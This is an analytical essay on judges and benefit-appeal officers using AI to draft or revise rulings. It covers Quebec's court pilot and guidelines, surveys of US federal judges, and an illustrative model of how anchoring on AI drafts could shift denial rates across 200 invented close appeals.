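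The evidence on AI editing supports this exclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a grammar correction that reversed the reason for a student's conclusion. A rule that allowed AI to polish rulings but not draft them would permit such a change. Plain grammar requests usually changed little, however, so this broad exclusion also prevents many harmless corrections.

A pilot project shows how much judges want this kind of help. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a 14-week trial in which 22 volunteer judges used nine specialised AI assistants. The court had configured the assistants to refuse requests for draft judgments. The writing assistant accounted for 479 of 893 sessions, and 17 of the 19 judges who answered the final survey used AI to revise or rephrase text.

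In the court's own evaluation, the writing assistant scored 9.8 out of 10 for fidelity to meaning, but only ten texts were tested. Even if none of them contained a serious change of meaning, the true rate of such changes could plausibly be as high as one text in four. The court also dropped its planned control group, so the pilot cannot show whether the assistants affected anyone's decisions. Most judges said the tools had not undermined their judgment, but they could have been anchored without noticing.

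The pilot's rules described an AI response as "a starting point, not a final result". By August, the courts had moved away from this idea. An optional checklist attached to the guidelines includes a step on cognitive anchoring, in which judges check whether they formulated their own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its text as the starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of their earlier thinking. This fits the evidence better than the pilot's wording, because an AI response used as a starting point is an anchor.

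The guidelines are weaker on summaries. Quebec's courts allow AI to produce a strictly descriptive summary of testimony, and they distinguish reporting what a witness said from selecting what is relevant. That distinction is hard to maintain, because every summary leaves something out. A summary of the invented hearing could be entirely accurate and never mention the transfer. The courts do require judges to check summaries against their notes, the recording or the transcript. Checking for missing facts as well as false ones would catch the omission, but it would also use up much of the time the summary saved.

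Nobody has measured how much time judges lose by following the guidelines. Two months into the pilot, 13 of the 17 judges surveyed reported moderate or significant time savings from AI, and a judge who follows the guidelines would give up some of those savings. Nobody has tested whether the guidelines make rulings more independent either, although they are the only safeguard here that courts have formally adopted for judges. In Pakistan, training shifted judges' use of JudgeGPT towards improving text, so instruction can change what judges ask AI to do. But Quebec's guidelines are recommendations, and they depend largely on judges applying them to themselves.

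Outsiders mostly notice AI use when it goes visibly wrong. CFJC Today reports that one Quebec decision came under suspicion in March 2026 because it cited cases that did not exist. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) reports that the Superior Court set aside a labour arbitrator's decision because AI had helped to write the reasons. A ruling with accurate citations but a conclusion taken from the AI would not attract such attention. A dated note of the judge's own analysis, made before she consulted the AI, would at least let a reviewer see whether her conclusion had changed, but the checklist that suggests keeping one is optional.

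## How far the findings carry over to adjudicators revising draft rulings

Quebec's courts advise judges not to let AI write any part of their reasons, but other courts and agencies are moving toward allowing it. Nobody has tested how adjudicators revise AI drafts, so the findings from analysts, doctors and writers apply to them only to the extent that the work is similar.

### Who revises AI drafts now

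The project closest to the invented benefit appeal is in Nevada. In 2024 the state's employment department hired Google to build a system that would read transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend decisions for human referees to review. It is unclear whether referees now use it in live appeals. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes argued entirely on documents. The system drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing.

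Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe the US courts' approach to AI as cautious and fragmented. Much depends on the individual judge. For *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, Wu (2026) interviewed three judges who use AI to help draft rulings and orders. One of them, the federal trial judge Xavier Rodriguez, had written a year earlier in *Judging AI* (2025) that he did not use generative AI to draft orders he would file, and would not do so for the time being. By April 2026 he sometimes did, in areas of law he knew well. Los Angeles County's trial court is also testing Learned Hand, an AI tool built for judges, on certain civil motions.

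Judges who use AI to draft rulings still seem to be a small minority. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their work, but of the 110 who said what they used it for, only two drafted case documents such as orders and opinions with it, and three edited them. With so few responses, the number of the country's 1,738 federal judges who draft with AI could be anywhere from a handful to roughly 110. The survey is also a year old, a long time for this technology.

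The answers may also understate AI use. Fifteen judges said they didn't use AI in their work after reporting that they used one of the listed tools for work. Jaitley and colleagues also think judges are more likely to under-report than over-report their staff's use of AI. In one Mississippi case, a law clerk used an AI program to write an order that Judge Henry Wingate issued without proper review, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025). A judge can therefore revise an AI draft while believing that a clerk wrote it.

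Nevada's planned system and the arbitration system both propose an outcome before the human reviewer has settled on one. The three judges Wu interviewed say they decide first and then have AI write the draft. A draft written after the decision can hardly anchor a judge on the outcome, but it can still affect the reasons and what they leave out.

Deciding first has a drawback, though. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that trying to justify a decision convinced them it was wrong. An AI system that can write fluent reasons for either side removes that check. The decision may also be less independent than it looks. Before a hearing, Rodriguez has AI prepare a timeline of the case and might ask it for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument, so he may have read the AI's account of the dispute before he decides.

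### Features that should weaken anchoring

Legal expertise probably protects adjudicators less than one would hope. Experience helped radiologists reject wrong suggestions but did not reliably protect the farm analysts, and judges who rejected a meritless motion still moved towards the figure in it. However, the farm analysts were new to farming, whereas an appeals officer may have decided hundreds of cases about people who quit their jobs. If she already has a firm view of what counts as good cause for quitting, a draft should move her less. Her experience would help little in cases where she is undecided.

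Having heard the witness should help more, because it gives the adjudicator material that did not come from the draft. An officer who heard the claimant describe asking for a transfer may notice that the draft omits the request. The film reviewers who already had an idea and the words for it were similarly hard to influence. But the farm analysts often abandoned a position they had stated, and memory of testimony fades if the draft arrives weeks after the hearing. An arbitrator in a documents-only case has no testimony to remember.

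The case record is a similar safeguard, but only if the adjudicator reads it herself. Rodriguez's test of AI drafting shows how the record can stop being independent of the AI. After deciding a voting-rights case with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcripts, he had a document-search tool draft findings on one claim. The tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 1,685 summaries of the documents, then wrote a 12-page answer from those summaries. Only two or three pages of the answer were relevant.

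A current model would do much better than this one. But whatever the model, a draft based on the summaries cannot include a fact that they omit, and an adjudicator who checks the draft against the same summaries would find that they agree. The tool also linked its statements to the transcript, which makes false statements easy to catch, but there is no link for a fact the summary left out.

The duty to give reasons protects an adjudicator from anchoring mainly when she has to work out the reasons herself, but most of the farm analysts justified their choices with the agent's arguments. Richard Re predicts in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024) that AI-assisted opinions will often be "less deliberative", which is consistent with what the analysts did.

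The chance of appeal should make adjudicators more careful, and appeals do catch some omissions. In September 2026, a Norwegian appeal court set aside an order that neither reported nor discussed the claimant's argument but addressed several arguments that nobody had made. Rett24's *Kjennelse opphevet etter KI-mistanke* (2026) reports a suspicion that AI wrote the order. This is a better result than the experiments with doctors would suggest, probably because the losing side knows what it argued. The claimant in the invented appeal would also know that she had mentioned the transfer.

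But she would have to appeal, perhaps without a lawyer, and the appeal body would have to agree that the omission mattered. Appeals and rules aimed at conspicuous errors are also weak checks on the outcome of a close case. Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) describes a New York bill that, despite the headline, would prohibit judges from using fabricated legal authority. A judge could follow that rule and still adopt every conclusion in an AI draft.

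### Features that should strengthen it

Caseload is the clearest of these. Pathologists gave an AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, and an officer with a heavy caseload has less time to go back to the record. AI may also be adding to that pressure by making cases easier to file. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of US federal courts, found that cases brought by people without lawyers in 2025 generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than such cases did before generative AI. These are not benefit appeals, but unrepresented claimants can use the same tools.

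A complete draft is also likely to influence an editor more than the short suggestions in the writing experiments, because it settles the order of the argument and leaves the editor to make additions. Christopher Patterson, a Florida chief judge, told Wu that once he has a draft, he can "plus it up with relevant facts" and further case law. This saves time, but some facts then enter the ruling after the AI has written the reasoning. A fact added then is more likely to become an extra sentence than to change the result.

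The effect of an official tool's authority is less clear. An agency that supplies a drafting system implies that its drafts are good enough to use, and an officer may worry about having to explain departures from them. Federal judges were more likely to have used Westlaw's AI research tool (38%) than ChatGPT (29%), and Jaitley and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the vendor and perceived reliability shape such choices. But this evidence doesn't show how closely judges follow a tool's output. In several studies, judges often overrode official risk-assessment software. Official backing may therefore add less to anchoring than the draft's reasons do.

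Repetition could weaken or strengthen anchoring. The farm analysts and the writers each had a single session with their assistant, while an appeals officer might revise hundreds of drafts a year. Over time she might notice that the system nearly always denies benefits when some part-time work remains, a pattern no analyst could have seen from one task. She might also stop checking the drafts closely, as the radiologists who approved more and more AI-generated reports without revision may have done.

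In close cases, an officer has less chance to learn whether the system's judgment is good, because she rarely finds out that a competently written denial should have been an award. If most drafts read well and nobody complains, her trust will grow either way. Repeated use therefore seems more likely to strengthen anchoring than to weaken it, though this is an inference from how the work is organised and no long-term experiment has tested it.

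Most of the protections depend on the adjudicator doing some of the work before she reads the draft, which a heavy caseload makes difficult. An adjudicator who has held the hearing, made notes and decided provisionally is much better placed to resist anchoring than the farm analysts were, but one who opens the draft first, with twenty minutes until the next hearing, may be worse placed than they were.

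### Rule-bound cases and close ones

In many appeals, a rule gives one correct answer. If claimants have 15 days to appeal and one files on day 40 with no excuse, the draft is either right or wrong. An officer who moves towards a correct draft improves her ruling, so the relevant evidence is the research on how often professionals catch errors. Doctors in that research missed many errors, but the case for AI drafting is still strongest in these appeals, because a system that makes few mistakes could leave fewer in the signed rulings than tired officers working alone would.

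The farm trial is the nearest evidence for close appeals. An agency worried by its results could use AI drafts only for rule-bound cases. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) summarises a paper that proposes a way to identify the parts of adjudication where capable models can be used without violating due process.

Somebody has to find the facts before anyone can tell whether a case is easy or close. In another invented appeal, the rules deny benefits to anyone dismissed for missing work without notice. The claimant testifies that she phoned the shop and left a message with a colleague, who never passed it on. A draft could state that "the claimant did not notify her manager", which is true, and the rule would then seem to leave nothing to decide. If the draft instead states that she left a message with a colleague,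 the officer has to consider whether that counts as notice. The first version makes a close case look easy, and an officer with a long list of cases would reasonably spend less time on it.

Small shifts in several findings can also add up. Suppose a claimant wins only if three separate findings go her way, and an unaided officer would make each of them in her favour 80% of the time. If the findings are independent, she wins about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the draft lowers each figure to 70%, she wins about 34% of the time, so a ten-point drop in each finding lowers her chance of winning by about 17 points. Similarly, in the farm trial, the analytical choices predicted most of the recommendations.

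In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, uses the term "micro-judgments" for choices such as which filing to read first, how to arrange the chronology and which facts deserve the most attention. She writes that by the time a judge sits down to decide, "much of the deciding has already happened". Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks make a related point in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026). They think the debate about AI and judicial discretion has largely overlooked a more basic capacity, the judge's ability to notice the salient facts and appreciate their importance.

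A draft's findings may favor one side because that side filed more, even if the model has no built-in preference. In Rodriguez's test, the tool applied the legal standard that the plaintiffs had argued for. He had applied the same standard himself, but he suspected that the tool did so simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. He couldn't confirm this, and it was one test of an old model. If the problem persists in newer systems, it would matter in benefit appeals, where an employer with a lawyer may file far more than a claimant who represents herself.

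Appeals are also relatively unlikely to correct findings of fact, because appeal bodies commonly defer to the person who heard the evidence. If that person took the findings from an AI-generated draft, the appeal body is deferring to the system that wrote it.

### An illustration with 200 close appeals

A simple model shows what anchoring could do to a caseload. Its figures are invented for illustration, apart from two values that come from the farm trial. Suppose that officers follow the draft with probability w and otherwise decide as they would have done alone:

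share denied = (1 − w) × human rate + w × draft rate

The human rate is the share of appeals that officers would deny unaided, and the draft rate is the share of drafts that recommend denial. In this model, w equals the flip rate. Officers who receive a denial draft deny a share of appeals equal to (1 − w) × human rate + w, and those who receive an award draft deny (1 − w) × human rate, so the difference is w.

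The table below uses a hypothetical 200 close appeals. Officers working without drafts deny 50% of them, or 100, while the drafts deny 70%. The two values of w correspond to the farm trial's 72-point effect on analytical choices and its 17-point effect on the final recommendation. The last two rows also assume that drafts and unaided officers agree no more often than by chance.

| Result for 200 close appeals | w = 0.17 | w = 0.72 |
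|---|---|---|
| Total denials | 107 | 129 |
| Awards that became denials | 12 | 50 |
| Denials that became awards | 5 | 22 |

(Rounding explains why the last column is off by one.)

The increase in denials is 200 × w × (70% − 50%), so it depends as much on how strongly the system leans toward denial as on how readily officers follow it. If the drafts recommended denial half the time, the agency's statistics would still show 100 denials whatever the value of w. But with w at 0.72, 72 of the 200 appeals would end differently, 36 in each direction. In practice, fewer outcomes would change, because the drafts and the officers respond to the same file and would probably agree more often than by chance.

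Neither value of w is a safe assumption for adjudicators. The 0.72 comes from people who were new to the subject, mostly had not stated a preference before the agent did, and worked with an agent instructed to argue for one side. An officer who has held the hearing would probably follow an ordinary draft less closely than those people followed the agent, but she might follow it more closely if she is hurried and the draft is complete.

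The 0.17 figure isn't a lower bound, because it is imprecise and leaves out the influence of the four analytical choices. In a draft ruling, the findings normally support the outcome, so both effects would influence an officer at once.

A single value of w is a simplification. An officer may follow drafts closely when she is undecided and ignore them when she remembers the witness. A few people may react against a draft, as one of the film reviewers did, which would make their w negative.

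An agency would need many cases to estimate w by comparing its denial rates before and after it introduced drafts. In 200 close appeals with a 50% denial rate, chance typically moves the total by about seven, so 107 denials would not be unusual. Even if the agency knew the human and draft rates exactly, its estimate of w from 200 appeals would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.33. A change in the economy or in the kinds of appeal people bring could also change the denial rate more than the drafts did.

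The draft rate is much easier to measure, because an agency can run the system on closed files without affecting anyone. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) propose a secure, judiciary-controlled environment for testing advanced models, which would suit these tests well. Measuring w would still require adjudicators to revise drafts that researchers had assigned at random.

### The case for keeping AI out of the draft

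The Norwegian Bar Association raised the problem of anchoring directly in its October 2026 response to draft guidance from Norway's court administration. According to Gräsberg (2026), in *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI*, the association warned that a well-written and apparently balanced draft can set the premises for the rest of the analysis, even if the judge meant to use AI only as a tool. It opposes courts using AI to weigh evidence, apply the law or give reasons, but might accept it for language, structure and proofreading once the judge has completed the legal content.

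This position is strong because it applies even when judges are careful and drafts are good. The farm analysts adopted an honest agent's choices, and a careful review would have found no error in those choices.

The most useful disagreement between the association and the court administration is about facts. The draft guidance would allow AI to draft factual summaries, check consistency and make templates from earlier cases. The association wants clearer limits, mandatory checks and a traceable record of how judges used AI. The association has good reason to worry about the summaries, even if they don't explicitly assess the evidence, because a finding of fact can settle so much.

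Asked to analyse an issue, today's AI tools arrange the chronology, frame the question and choose the authorities within seconds, and the judge sees only the polished result. Dominguez Braswell thinks that systems which hide these steps are far more dangerous than ones that invent citations. This description of the risk seems right. Invented citations can at least be counted, but nobody has compared the harm from the two problems.

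She would rather redesign AI systems than have judges avoid them. A system could ask judges to frame the issue first and then show their wording beside the parties', or record their first instinct and return it to them later. It could also flag facts that judges seem to be assuming and show whether the record supports those facts. She acknowledges that a badly designed prompt could harden a first instinct instead of testing it, and that these designs need validation.

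Another objection does not depend on flip rates. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana accepts AI for proofreading and editing but not for decisions, because people want "a human being struggling through the difficulties of a case", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Letters From Our Readers*. On this view, a claimant is owed a person's own consideration of her appeal even if an AI-assisted ruling would be just as correct.

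### The case for AI-assisted rulings

McCormack (2026), in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, points out that law clerks and staff attorneys already draft memos and tentative rulings, which judges revise and sign. American courts have worked this way for more than a century without anyone calling it an abdication. McCormack is a former chief justice of Michigan and a former head of the American Arbitration Association, so she has been close to institutions that adopted AI tools. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who opposes shaming people for using AI, extended that position to judges in *Against AI-Shaming v2* (December 2026).

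The comparison with clerks deserves serious attention. Dominguez Braswell describes a clerk's memo as framing the issues, building the chronology and selecting the authorities, after which the clerk's thinking merges with the judge's. Nobody seems to have measured how often judges would reach the opposite result if a clerk's memo had argued for it. That rate might be as high as it was among the farm analysts. Even without a draft, judges are anchored by lawyers' demands, legal caps and the order of cases. It would be unfair to hold AI drafts to a standard of independence that courts have never met.

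The comparison leaves out differences among clerks. A lean shared by all the drafts does harm that the same amount of anchoring on many different people would not. In the model above, suppose that judges follow clerks' drafts with w at 0.72, but that the clerks' leans vary and average out to a 50% denial rate. The court still denies 100 of the 200 appeals. If it replaces the clerks with one system that recommends denial 70% of the time, denials rise to 129, even if judges are exactly as independent as before.

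Defenders of AI drafts rightly point out that a system's lean is easier to find and correct than a clerk's. A court can give the system the same closed file a hundred times, then change one fact and run it again, which it could hardly do with a clerk. But this helps only if somebody does the testing and repeats it whenever the vendor changes the model.

The comparison also fits some adjudicators better than others. A benefit-appeal officer who has no clerk would be choosing between writing the ruling herself and revising an AI draft, so the draft would add a new influence rather than replace a clerk's.

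McCormack's other argument is about delay. She describes a single mother whose motion has been waiting for 14 months and judges too overloaded to give each case the attention it deserves. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, thinks such pressure will probably make AI drafting irresistible. Someone who can't pay rent while an appeal is pending may well be better off getting a slightly less independent ruling next week than waiting until next year for an independent one.

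That argument is strongest in rule-bound cases, where faster drafting takes away little of officers' independence and may reduce errors. In close cases, it depends on how the time saved is used. If officers use it to read the record before opening the draft, AI could leave them better informed than they are now. If the agency gives them more appeals instead, they will have no extra time to question the drafts.
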